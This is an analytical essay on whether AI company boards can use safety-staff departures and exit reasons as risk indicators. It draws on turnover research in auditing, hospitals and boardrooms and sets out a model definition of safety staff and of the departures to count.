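# Safety-Team Departures and Exit Data as Risk Indicators for AI Company Boards

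## Why a board would count safety departures

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety staff test what new models can do, study why models misbehave and work on ways to keep them under control. Since 2024, some of these staff have publicly explained why they left, and outsiders have treated their departures as evidence about the companies.

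A company's board of directors can track safety departures systematically by asking for regular counts, along with the reasons people gave for leaving, and deciding beforehand what count will require an investigation. Whether this is worth doing depends on what a departure is evidence of.

### What directors can see

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, approves major decisions, and oversees how management handles risk. Many directors do not work at the company. In May 2026, as Palazzolo reported in The Information, Anthropic had around 3,000 employees and seven directors. Two of the directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, were Anthropic executives. The other five included a co-founder of Netflix and the chief executives of the drug maker Novartis and the software company Confluent. Outside directors like these rely on what management reports to them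 and what they think to ask about, so they have no direct way of noticing that a testing team has become demoralized.

This can go wrong. In November 2023 OpenAI's independent directors tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. As Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, recounts it, they did not trust Altman to share safety information candidly. Altman kept the job and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats. Departure figures have an advantage in such a situation, because they come from personnel records that an internal auditor can check. A director who wants them does not have to rely on an executive's opinion of how the safety work is going. (The reasons people give for leaving are softer.)

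In risk management, a figure like this is called a key risk indicator, which a company tracks over time because a change in it may signal rising risk. Beasley, Branson and Hancock (2010), in *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management*, give the example of a chain of family buffet restaurants whose managers worry about falling revenue. By the time sales figures drop, the customers have already gone. The managers know that families eat out less when petrol is expensive, so they watch petrol price forecasts and oil futures, and when prices climb they shift their marketing to cheaper menu options.

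The petrol price is the indicator, and its threshold is the level at which somebody must act. For example, the managers might decide in January that a rise of 15% within three months will trigger the new marketing. Deciding this early helps, because once prices are rising everyone can find a reason why this rise is different.

Beasley and colleagues recommend finding good indicators by starting from the loss a company fears and working backwards through the events that would lead to it. An indicator closer to the root cause gives management more time to respond. In one of their examples, the feared event is a breach of the conditions on a company's debt, and the early indicators include turnover among key staff. The same method works for a frontier developer. Suppose the feared event is the release of a model with a dangerous ability that nobody detected because someone cut a test short or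 skipped it. The people who knew how to run that test may have resigned beforehand.

COSO, a committee of five accounting and auditing associations that publishes guidance on risk management, encouraged management in 2009 to include key risk indicators in the information it prepares for boards. In a 2010 paper for COSO, Beasley and colleagues cautioned that a poorly designed indicator can create a false sense of security. This caution applies with some force to departures.

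### Symptom and lost capacity

A departure can indicate a problem with how a company handles safety, because the person leaving may have seen its test results, heard its internal arguments, and lost confidence as a result. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 for fear that AI might wipe out humanity, and explained the decision in a post on X that spread widely. A board would want to know how much of that decision came from fear of AI in general and how much from any complaints about Anthropic in particular.

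A departure can also cause risk, whatever the person thought of the company. Testing and restraining a frontier model takes rare skills, and a company is less able to do it when people with those skills leave. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in October 2026 is a clear example. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, they write that they were immensely proud to have been part of the team. They did not resign in protest, so their departure is not direct evidence of whether they had lost confidence in the company. But whoever was right about the dismissals, OpenAI lost all three from its safety work. Wang had co-led the programme for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni had worked on tests for misaligned behaviour. Korbak had been investigating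 why it had become harder to monitor OpenAI's newest models by reading their written reasoning.

Only some departures are symptoms, while every unreplaced one costs capacity. A board therefore needs a separate figure for each. Imagine two companies, each with a safety team of 40:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Departures in the year | 8 | 4 |
| Of these, over safety concerns | 1 | 4 |
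| Posts still empty at year's end | 6 | 0 |

Company A has the higher attrition rate (departures divided by average headcount), and a director who saw only that rate would worry about A. That worry is justified, because 15% of A's safety posts are empty. Company B is fully staffed and has half as many departures, but everyone who left did so over safety, which its board would not learn from a staffing report. A fully staffed team may also be less capable than it was before the departures, because a new hire may need months to learn tests that the previous person designed.

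### Why leaving carries information

The best-known theory of what it means to leave an organisation comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit alerts managers that something is wrong, but they may not find out what, because a person who is leaving has little interest in improving the place. Managers learn the details through voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave.

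People often use this theory to argue that departures are informative because leaving requires sacrifice, which goes beyond the original. Looking back on the book, Hirschman wrote that he had generally considered exit to require no sacrifice except where loyalty is present, and had regarded voice as the demanding option. Safety staff plausibly fall under the exception. Many took the job because they think AI is dangerous and want to do something about it, so resigning means giving up more than a salary.

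After the OpenAI departures of 2024, Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued that OpenAI was perhaps the best place in the world for a researcher worried about AI to work. It had the strongest models to study and a great deal of money, and its employees would be well placed to sound the alarm if a truly dangerous system appeared. A researcher who leaves therefore gives up a chance to work on the problem they say matters most. Salib considers another explanation, that safety work had become obsolete and its leaders were trying to stay relevant. He rejects it because the most senior people who left could have moved to equally prestigious work at OpenAI on making models more capable.

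A departure is stronger evidence of lost confidence in the company when leaving means giving up a lot, provided this deters contented staff more than disillusioned ones. Suppose 40 of a company's 200 safety staff have lost confidence in it and 160 have not. If leaving means giving up little, perhaps 20% of the disillusioned and 10% of the contented leave in a year. That makes 8 disillusioned leavers and 16 contented ones, so one in three leavers has lost confidence. If leaving means giving up a lot, the contented have little reason to do it and their rate might fall to 2.5%, while the rate for the disillusioned falls to 10%. Four people then leave from each group, and the share rises to one in two. If both rates had fallen by the same proportion, the share would have stayed at one in three.

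The argument rests on an assumption about who is deterred from leaving, and Salib overstates it when he writes that the only reason to leave would be that OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work. People also leave because they are exhausted or want to start something of their own. How much they give up depends on what else is available. OpenAI alumni work in several of Anthropic's departments, according to Palazzolo, and all seven of Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI in 2020. A researcher who can do the same work at a rival with comparable models gives up much less than one who leaves the field. If no reason is given, a board should treat a move to a rival as weaker evidence of a safety problem than a departure from the field.

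A board may also learn about a company's leaders from departures. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* presents Hirschman's theory as a game in which exit is costly and an organisation's leaders may be able to prevent it by changing policy. On that view, a company loses someone it wanted to keep either because its leaders did not know what would have changed the person's mind or because they were unwilling to do it, and directors can ask which was the case.

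### What a count of departures misses

People usually argue before they resign. A researcher who objects to a release may spend months raising the matter and leave only after losing, by which time the model is out. A resignation is therefore a lagging indicator of such a dispute. It gives earlier warning of lost capacity to test models, because the company may still have time to hire before the next one is due for testing.

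A harder problem is that people who stay may be just as worried. In the invented example with costly exit, 36 of the 40 disillusioned staff had not left by the end of the year. Raising the cost of leaving makes each departure stronger evidence of concern, but it also makes an absence of departures less reassuring. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, a sign of concern among people who stay that a count of departures would miss.

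They also write that the firings, and the way OpenAI communicated about them, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is the account of three people with a grievance, and a board would need to hear others. If it is right, though, voice and exit can fail at the same time. Staff keep quiet because they fear dismissal and stay because they still believe in the work, so the departure count would be reassuringly low even though they had concerns.

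*Taking Voice Seriously*, a later contribution to the debate over Hirschman, argues that leaders in politics and public services respond to discontent when members can leave easily, and also when members can't leave and organise instead. Leaders are less responsive between these two extremes. Safety staff are probably in this middle position, since the most sought-after researchers can go elsewhere and may leave behind colleagues with less influence. A low departure rate is good news only if the board also has evidence that people feel free to object.

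### What frontier developers report to their boards

Many AI companies have published safety frameworks that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, revised in 2026) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. On each criterion, 0% means that the framework does not mention the matter, 25% that it covers it in part with sparse detail, and 75% that it covers it well.

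Three of the criteria are relevant to departures. The risk reporting criterion covers whether the framework sets out what risk information goes to senior management and the board, in what format and how often. The risk culture criterion covers practices such as training and safety drills. The speak-up culture criterion covers whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to let employees raise breaches of the rules.

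| Company | Risk reporting | Risk culture | Speak-up culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 10% | 25% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Meta | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 75% | 10% |
| Magic | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Cohere | 0% | 10% | 0% |

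These scores are for documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The Anthropic scores are for a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI, which produced the assessment, also helped write G42's framework.

Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest marks for risk reporting, in both cases for reports about models. Anthropic's board receives one report on a model's capabilities and another on the safeguards around it. OpenAI prepares a similar pair for an internal advisory group. Its board also has a Safety and Security Committee that can require further reports from management, so the committee could request departure figures at any time. Stelling and colleagues describe model capability as the primary key risk indicator for frontier AI, and none of the three criteria covers staff turnover.

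A few AI companies treat employees as a source of information about risk. NVIDIA interviews its engineering teams about early warning signs. xAI may survey employees for their views on where AI is heading. Anthropic's policy lets staff report breaches anonymously to the executive responsible for the policy, and provides a route to the board for complaints about that executive. Anthropic also committed not to bind current or former employees to non-disparagement agreements (promises not to criticise the company) that could discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. This matters for any departure indicator because people who have signed such agreements may not give their real reasons for leaving.

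None of the reporting provisions that Stelling and colleagues describe mentions departures. One web search and one news search in late 2026 found no frontier developer that says its board receives departure data. These limited searches did not cover securities filings or the companies' current frameworks, and a board may receive such figures without the company announcing it.

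## What staff turnover has predicted in other industries

Researchers have compared staff turnover with later results in companies, audit firms, hospitals and boardrooms. Higher turnover has usually gone with worse results, though most of the measured effects were small. In the boardroom study, departures predicted lawsuits or restated accounts only when the researchers excluded those that anyone could have expected.

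### Turnover and company performance

*Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock, Allen and colleagues, 2013) pooled the results of 48 studies and found that organisations with higher turnover tended to do worse. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, the correlation between turnover and profit was −0.03, as John Boudreau explained in the magazine CFO. The correlation with measures of quality and safety was −0.12.

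Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. That share is 1.4% for quality and safety and about 0.1% for profit. If turnover had nothing to do with safety, 50 out of 100 companies with above-median turnover would have a safety record worse than the median. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.12 raises that number to about 54, and a correlation of −0.03 raises it to about 51. A director who knows only that a company's turnover is above the median therefore knows very little about how safe the company is.

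Two other reviews also linked turnover to worse performance. Heavey, Holwerda and Hausknecht (2013), in *Causes and Consequences of Collective Turnover*, drew 694 results from 82 studies and generally found the relationships they expected. A larger review, *Collective turnover*, used 2,149 results from 159 studies and found a stronger link where managers were leaving too. The harm from a given rise in turnover also depended on how high turnover already was, and there were signs that departures prompt further departures.

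People also leave companies that are already failing, so a correlation between turnover and poor results can't show which came first. *Employee Turnover and Firm Performance* (Li, Lourie and colleagues, 2022) calculated turnover from employees' online profiles and compared it with company results one quarter later. Companies with higher turnover went on to have lower sales growth and lower return on assets (profit relative to what the company owns). The pattern was stronger in small firms and young firms. Employees may have left because they saw trouble coming, in which case turnover would still be a warning, but a board should respond to it differently.

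### Auditors and accountants

Unlike safety staff, most of the employees in those studies were not there to catch other people's mistakes. Auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's published accounts, are a closer parallel. When they miss an error, the company may later have to issue a correction, called a restatement.

*Individual Auditor Turnover and Audit Quality* (Ma, Wan and colleagues, 2022) used the résumés of more than 106,000 auditors at the Big 4, the four largest accounting firms. Offices with higher turnover were more likely to give a wrong opinion on a client's internal financial controls, and their clients were more likely to restate annual reports. *Audit Personnel Turnover, Auditor Labor Market, and Audit Quality* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which covered 200,708 auditors, also found more misstated accounts among the clients of high-turnover offices. The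 University at Buffalo (2025) reported that, at 20 large US firms between 2010 and 2017, offices that lost staff did poorer audits and lost more clients.

Both Big 4 studies found that the damage came mainly from people who chose to leave, and was worse when they were experienced. Research on audit firms with mostly private clients, described in IÉSEG's *researchers study impact of audit employee turnover in a private company setting*, found that resignations were associated with worse audits but dismissals were not. Dismissals may even have been associated with better audits, presumably because the firms were dismissing people who did poor work. Firms coped better with departures when they had more partners per employee and when they replaced leavers quickly.

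Quickly replacing people who leave may not be enough, however. *Accounting staff turnover may lead to future financial reporting problems* (Richter, 2026) describes a study of accounting departments at more than 1,600 companies between 2008 and 2021. The researchers distinguished net departures, net hiring and churn, where a company replaces the people who leave. Churn predicted later misstatements, late filings and delayed earnings announcements, even though it leaves headcount unchanged. The connection was strongest where the accounting was complex and qualified accountants were hard to find.

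Nearly all of this research relies on what people post about their own careers, but Christensen, Newton and Wilkins used internal data from one global accounting firm. According to Florida State University's *Managing employee turnover, workload at auditing firms key to maintaining quality* (2021), they examined workload alongside staff continuity and concluded that a firm has to manage both to maintain audit quality. An AI company could do the same with its own records, which would include information unavailable on LinkedIn, such as how many hours the remaining testers were working.

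### The rule that would have published auditor retention

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, tried to turn this kind of information into a public indicator. On 21 November 2024 it adopted a rule requiring audit firms to report a standard set of figures. The rule needed approval from the SEC, the US securities regulator, to take effect, and the PCAOB submitted it the next day.

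The rule covered firms that were lead auditor to at least one of the larger listed companies. The accounting firm Pease Bell lists eight metrics:

- involvement of partners and managers
- workload
- training hours
- experience of audit staff
- experience in the client's industry
- retention of audit staff
- allocation of audit hours
- restatement history

Thomson Reuters reported that investor advocates had pushed for figures like these for years because shareholders vote on whether to keep a company's auditor and have little information to guide them. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, objected that the requirements would harm US capital markets. It also warned, in a statement quoted in WICPA's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules on firm and engagement metrics* (2025), that they could drive small and medium-sized firms out of auditing public companies.

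The PCAOB withdrew the rule on 11 February 2025, less than three months after adopting it, along with a companion rule on other reporting by audit firms, according to the SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025) reported that the decision followed discussions with the SEC, which had changed direction under the Trump administration. The AICPA called the decision "the right one." Both rules stayed on the PCAOB's agenda at the time, though Thomson Reuters doubted that revised versions would appear within four years.

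The AICPA's objections were about what would happen if every firm had to report, so they have little force against a board that collects the figures for its own use. A different weakness of the design was that firms would have reported retention only for the firm as a whole. Ma and colleagues found that turnover in an individual office still mattered after accounting for firm-wide turnover, so a firm-wide figure could hide an office in trouble. The same would happen at an AI company with 3,000 employees, 40 of whom work on safety. If ten of the 40 resigned in a year, that would add a third of a percentage point to the company's attrition rate and 25 points to the safety team's.

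### Nurses and patient deaths

Hospitals offer a better test of timing because they record staff movements and deaths every month. *Nurse and doctor turnover and patient outcomes in NHS acute trusts* (Moscelli, Mello and colleagues, 2024) compared monthly turnover at 148 English hospital trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals, with deaths among patients admitted the following month. The study covered April 2010 to March 2019.

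The study compared each trust's turnover in a given month with that trust's average for the year, so the result could not come from badly run trusts that always had both high turnover and high mortality. It also controlled for the number of nurses and doctors employed, so the effect was in addition to any effect of having fewer staff.

When monthly nurse turnover rose by one standard deviation (a usual-sized change, equal to about 20 extra nurses leaving a typical trust of about 1,700), 35 more patients died within 30 days for every 100,000 admitted. That is a 1.3% increase on the average of 2,690. The article gives 8.89%, but that figure comes from treating 239 extra deaths across the whole country as 239 per 100,000 admissions. When senior doctor turnover rose by one standard deviation, there were 14 more deaths per 100,000. There was no clear effect on patients admitted for planned treatment.

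The period of measurement mattered as well. The association almost doubled when the researchers averaged turnover over nine months, then weakened at twelve.

If turnover rose this much in every trust at once, the 239 extra deaths would occur every month, which is worth preventing. Yet the correlation between nurse turnover and mortality was only about 0.06, because many other things affect whether patients die. Mortality was 460 per 100,000 higher between January and March than between April and June, which is 13 times the effect of the extra nurses leaving. A hospital board could therefore forecast next month's deaths better from the time of year than from turnover figures.

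The effect in children's intensive care looks somewhat larger. *Pediatric Intensive Care Nurse Staffing Measures and Patient Outcomes* covers 20 US units that reported nurse turnover. In 2022, a unit with turnover 10% above the median had about 195 complications per 10,000 patient-days, against a baseline of 185. Turnover and complications were measured in the same year, so a run of bad months may also have driven nurses away.

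### Directors who leave unexpectedly

The audit and hospital studies mostly concern the capacity lost when staff leave. The best evidence on departures as a symptom of underlying problems comes from research on company directors. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, studied 7,154 departures of independent directors from 2,282 US companies between 1999 and 2010.

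Most directors leave for routine reasons, above all age. The researchers built a statistical model to estimate how likely each director was to stay another year, based on the director's age, other jobs, attendance and committee seats, and the company's size and recent performance. If the estimated chance of staying was above 75% but the director left, they called the departure a surprise. About 30% of departures met this definition. They preferred this method to asking directors why they left, partly because earlier research had found that departing directors generally do not give their true reasons.

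Return on assets fell after departures in general, and the researchers traced the fall to the surprise ones. All departures taken together did not predict any of the events below in the following twelve months. Surprise departures did:

| Event in the next 12 months | Average company | After a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement involving irregularities | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud | 3.8% | 4.7% |
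| Extreme monthly fall in the share price | 13.8% | 15.1% |
| Any of these, or a badly received takeover | 18.8% | 21.9% |

The risk of a restatement rose by a quarter, much more than anything in the hospital figures. Even so, 78 out of 100 companies that lost a director unexpectedly had none of these events in the next year.

To find out whether the departures caused the trouble, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at 124 directors who died in office. A death removes a director just as suddenly but has nothing to do with what that director knew. Companies did no worse after these deaths, so the researchers concluded that directors had been leaving because they saw problems ahead. This test is fairly weak, because about 23 of the 124 companies would be expected to have a bad event anyway, and the effect in the table would add only four more, which is hard to tell from chance.

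Fahlenbrach and colleagues suggest structuring directors' pay so that quitting before bad news costs them money. If departures from a safety team are also a warning sign, a retention bonus might preserve skills the company needs, but it would also suppress the warning without fixing its cause.

### Risk officers and banks

Compliance and risk officers would be another natural comparison, since they too work inside the company they are meant to restrain. Four searches in late 2026 found no study of whether their departures come before misconduct. The nearest evidence concerns whether having them helps. After the financial crisis, US law required banks above a certain size to appoint a chief risk officer and set up a risk committee of the board. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* compares banks subject to the requirement with banks that were exempt, and finds no effect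 on how much risk they took. Perhaps some of these officers had little influence. If so, their departure would do the bank little harm, though it might still show what they thought of the bank.

One study of banks covers a rare disaster, the 2008 financial crisis. According to Klement's investment newsletter, Mukharlyamov (2023) found that banks with 8% higher staff turnover saw their shares fall 13.2% further in 2008 than banks with average turnover. The same pattern appeared in the Asian financial crisis of 1997. The study covers bank employees in general, and their turnover may have reflected a culture in which people took risks because they expected to leave before the losses arrived. That is close to the opposite of a safety researcher resigning because the risks are too high.

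### Whether the findings carry over to AI companies

The first difficulty is that safety teams are small. One resignation from a team of 40 is 2.5% of the staff, while a typical swing in monthly nurse turnover in the English hospitals was 1.2 percentage points. A single researcher moving abroad with a spouse would therefore produce a change about twice that size. A safety team is too small to average out such chance departures the way a large unit does.

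Serious failures are also rare. The restatement result for directors is based on 183 restatements in 11,660 company-years (a company-year is one company observed for one year). The twelve companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored would need more than 970 years to produce that much data. No board will be able to show from its own history whether its departure indicator works.

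Because serious safety failures are rare, most warnings based on departures would also be false alarms. Suppose a frontier developer has a 2% chance of a serious safety failure in a given year, and unexpected departures raise that chance by a quarter, as they did for financial restatements. The chance would then be 2.5%. Out of 1,000 such warnings, 975 would be followed by a year with no serious failure. Of the 25 failures that did occur, 20 would be expected even without the departures. An indicator this weak can justify a few days of interviews with the safety team, but not, by itself, delaying a release or replacing an executive.

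The effect might be larger at a frontier developer. The audit studies found more damage where the work was complex, the departing staff were experienced and replacements were scarce, and Li and colleagues found a stronger link in young companies. All of these conditions apply to frontier AI. A new auditor can also look up published standards, whereas a safety team may lose the person who invented its tests. But nobody has measured the effect in an AI company, and competition for researchers tends to weaken the link by adding departures unrelated to safety.

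The finding that dismissals did no harm in auditing applies least well to AI companies. An audit firm that dismisses someone is probably enforcing its standards. An AI company might be doing the same, or it might be removing someone who objected to a release, and a board can't use the auditing result to tell which.

A board can partly get around the rarity of disasters by tracking more immediate outcomes. Hancock and colleagues found that turnover affects financial results through such outcomes, and the accounting study counted late filings as well as misstatements. A frontier developer could record how many planned safety tests it finished before each release, how many it shortened, and how late the results arrived. Unfinished, shortened or late tests are likely to be far more common than disasters, so the company could see within a few years whether they increase after people leave, although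 the answer would still be rough with so few teams.

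## Who counts as safety staff and what counts as leaving

A company that wants to know whether its safety testing gets worse after people leave must first decide who counts as safety staff and what counts as leaving. Either choice can change the measured attrition rate by a factor of several.

### How far published headcounts disagree

Public estimates of how many people work on safety at OpenAI range from 15 to about 200. The low figure comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a blog post that estimated full-time technical AI safety staff at 15 for OpenAI, 30 for Google DeepMind and 40 for Anthropic. These figures cover only teams that work full-time on safety research or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The post also listed ten more people working on governance at OpenAI and ten more at Google DeepMind. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn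 profiles and published research, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess. One reader was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so low, and another thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people.

The high figure comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board. He said in court during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that about 200 people work on safety there, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). Kolter described a much wider range of work than the low figure covers, including guardrails, evaluations, investigations and the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI also grew between the two estimates, but most of the gap is probably due to their different definitions of safety work. Three departures would be 20% of the staff on the narrow count and 1.5%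 on the wide one.

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tried to count safety staff across several AI companies. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) calls the count "a rough estimate" and suggests that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, gives Olson's figures as about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. Mentat points out that the column did not define "safety" roles, although alignment research and content moderation, for example, are different jobs.

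Mentat also reports about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, but it is unclear whether Olson produced those numbers. If they belong to the same count, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had about 170 between them, compared with 70 in the 2025 post. OpenAI also goes from having the fewest safety staff of the three large companies on the narrow count to having more than half of the four-company total on the wide one. A director comparing OpenAI with its rivals could reach opposite conclusions depending on which source management used.

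Claims about departures also depend on who counts as safety staff. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most tasks.) If OpenAI had calculated the same departures as a share of everyone in the teams Kolter described, the result would probably have been much smaller, and both figures could have been correct.

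### Three ways to define the group

The easiest definition is everyone in the safety team on the organisation chart. But it leaves out people who do safety work in other departments, such as an engineer on a product team who builds filters for dangerous requests. It also lets whoever draws the chart change the count. Kolter said other teams at OpenAI were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness, two safety teams the company closed in 2024. A count tied to those teams would have ended when they did, even though some of the work continued.

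A company can instead count everyone who does safety work, whatever team they are on. A reorganisation doesn't change this count, because it depends on what people do. But it is hard to decide what counts as safety work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of research, covers technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from causing large unintended harm. It leaves out misuse, policy and security. That is a reasonable limit for a survey, but at a frontier developer it would exclude someone who tests whether a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, and a board would want to know if that person left.

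The company can avoid most arguments about who counts as safety staff by listing the activities that qualify and setting a minimum share of working time that an employee must spend on them, such as half. It should then classify each employee when they join or change roles. If managers wait until someone resigns, they may be tempted to decide that the person never really did safety work.

The narrowest option is to count only critical roles, meaning those whose vacancy would stop or delay an important safety test or decision. A company can identify them by going through its planned tests and asking who could run each one if the usual person left. Some of these roles may be held by junior staff, such as the only engineer who understands the software behind a test. A company that tracked only critical roles would catch the most damaging departures but could miss the loss of a third of its junior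 researchers.

The list also needs to extend well beyond the head of safety. When Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of Safety Systems, left in 2026, Gizmodo remarked on the turnover in the company's safety leadership. The earlier departures it listed included Jan Leike, who led Superalignment; Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness; and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health. A board that watched only one of these posts would have missed most of the departures.

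The three definitions can give very different results for the same year. For example, a developer might have a safety team of 40 and another 80 people doing safety work elsewhere, with eight of the 120 in critical roles. During the year, four people leave the team and five of the other 80 leave. Two of these nine held critical roles.

| Definition | People counted | Departures | Share leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
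| Team on the organisation chart | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Everyone doing safety work | 120 | 9 | 7.5% |
| Critical roles | 8 | 2 | 25% |

The count of everyone doing safety work is the best main indicator, because a reorganisation distorts it least. The organisation-chart figure is a useful check. If the two move in opposite directions, directors can ask whether management has moved people between departments. Percentages mean little for eight critical roles, because a single departure adds 12.5 points. For those roles, the board should see a list showing how long each person has been in post and who could take over.

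### Which events to count

Companies usually record attrition when someone leaves the payroll. A safety indicator also has to count people who stop doing safety work but stay at the company.

Resignations are straightforward to count, except for the date. A researcher may give notice in March and leave in June, so a company that counts the resignation on the day of notice can report it to its board up to a quarter earlier. It should still include the researcher in its headcount until they leave.

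Dismissals belong in the total too, since they also reduce the team's capacity. A count of resignations alone would have missed the three dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026. It would also let managers lower the figure by recording an unwelcome resignation as a redundancy.

Transfers are easier to overlook. In 2024, OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry to a different role in its research organisation, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Mądry had set up the company's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The team lost its leader, but OpenAI's attrition rate did not change because Mądry still worked there. A company should record a transfer out of safety when someone's new job puts them below the minimum share of safety work. It should list transfers on a separate line, because people also change jobs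 for a promotion or out of boredom.

Someone on six months' leave is still an employee but can't run tests. A company can list them as absent after about 90 days and count them as a departure only if they decide not to return. Parental leave and illness usually aren't evidence of a safety problem. The board needs only the number of people absent, and in a small team, giving the reasons could reveal someone's medical history.

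### When a team closes and nobody leaves

In September 2024 Sam Altman announced that Joshua Achiam would lead a new Mission Alignment team at OpenAI. Its job was to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI closed the team in February 2026, according to the technology news site TNW. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and given Achiam the title of "chief futurist."

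These moves added nothing to OpenAI's attrition rate. A board that received figures for each team would have seen no departures from Mission Alignment in February and no line for the team afterwards. A count based on the work people do would depend on their new jobs. For example, it would correctly show three transfers out of safety if three of the seven had moved into product development, and none if all seven had continued the same work on other teams.

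It is debatable whether the seven were safety staff. TNW describes Mission Alignment as the successor to Superalignment, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, but promoting a mission could equally be communications work. A written list of the activities that count as safety work would have settled this when the team was formed, before anyone had a reason to prefer one answer.

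Former members of a closed team may also leave later. If two of the seven had resigned from a product team in August, a strict count of safety staff would have missed them, even if they left because of the closure. A company should keep tracking former safety staff for a year after a closure or transfer and report any who leave.

Companies and news outlets may disagree about whether a safety team has closed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and assigned responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders in these areas all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The two accounts may describe much the same arrangement, so a board would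 learn little by asking only whether the team still exists. It could instead ask whether the team still has its own manager and staff list, and who now does each of its tasks.

A reorganisation need not weaken safety work. When OpenAI merged its safety organisation into research in July 2026, one stated aim was to give safety staff a more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches, TNW reported. Some months later, a board can check who took part in those decisions and whether the planned tests were finished on time.

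### People who leave from other departments

A strict definition of safety staff leaves out some of the people whose reasons for leaving would matter most to a board. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) describes Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic over extinction risk after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. An indicator limited to safety staff would not count Coxon's departure. Broadening the definition to include pretraining researchers would fix this, but it would make the safety team's departures harder to see among those of a much larger group.

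A better solution is a second count of people outside the safety group who leave and give a safety concern as a reason, whether in an exit interview, a resignation letter or a public statement. This would take little extra work. A company with 3,000 employees and 15% attrition loses 450 people a year, and one question on the exit form would cover most of them.

The board should see this as a count, separate from the attrition rate. Five such departures from a company of 3,000 would be 0.17% of staff, which looks negligible, but five people in different departments raising the same concern would be worth investigating.

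This count misses people who keep their reasons to themselves, and it may rise just because AI risk is in the news. Coxon's post was viewed 159 million times, according to Newton, and people who resigned in the following weeks may have been more likely to mention safety even if they would have left anyway. A board should read what departing staff wrote before treating a rise as a sign of trouble inside the company.

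### A model definition

Any definition will need revising as the company changes, and a revision can create a false trend. Suppose a safety team of 40 loses four people a year, an attrition rate of 10%. The company then starts counting its 60 content moderators, of whom three leave each year, as safety staff. The new group of 100 loses seven people a year, so the rate falls to 7% even though just as many people are leaving. The company can avoid this false improvement by recalculating the earlier year for the same group of 100, which also gives a rate of 7%.

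The following definition includes a rule for this. The cut-offs are starting points, which a company can adjust before it begins counting.

1. Safety staff are employees who spend at least half their working time on testing models for dangerous abilities or misbehaviour, research into making models behave as intended, monitoring and restraining models in use, preventing misuse, protecting models from theft, or preparing the safety case for a release.
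2. The company labels each employee when they join or change jobs, and keeps dated records of these labels. Nobody may change a person's label after that person gives notice or the company decides to dismiss them. An internal auditor checks a sample every year.
3. Each January, the head of safety and the board's risk committee agree on a list of critical roles, including any post whose holder is the only person able to run a required test.
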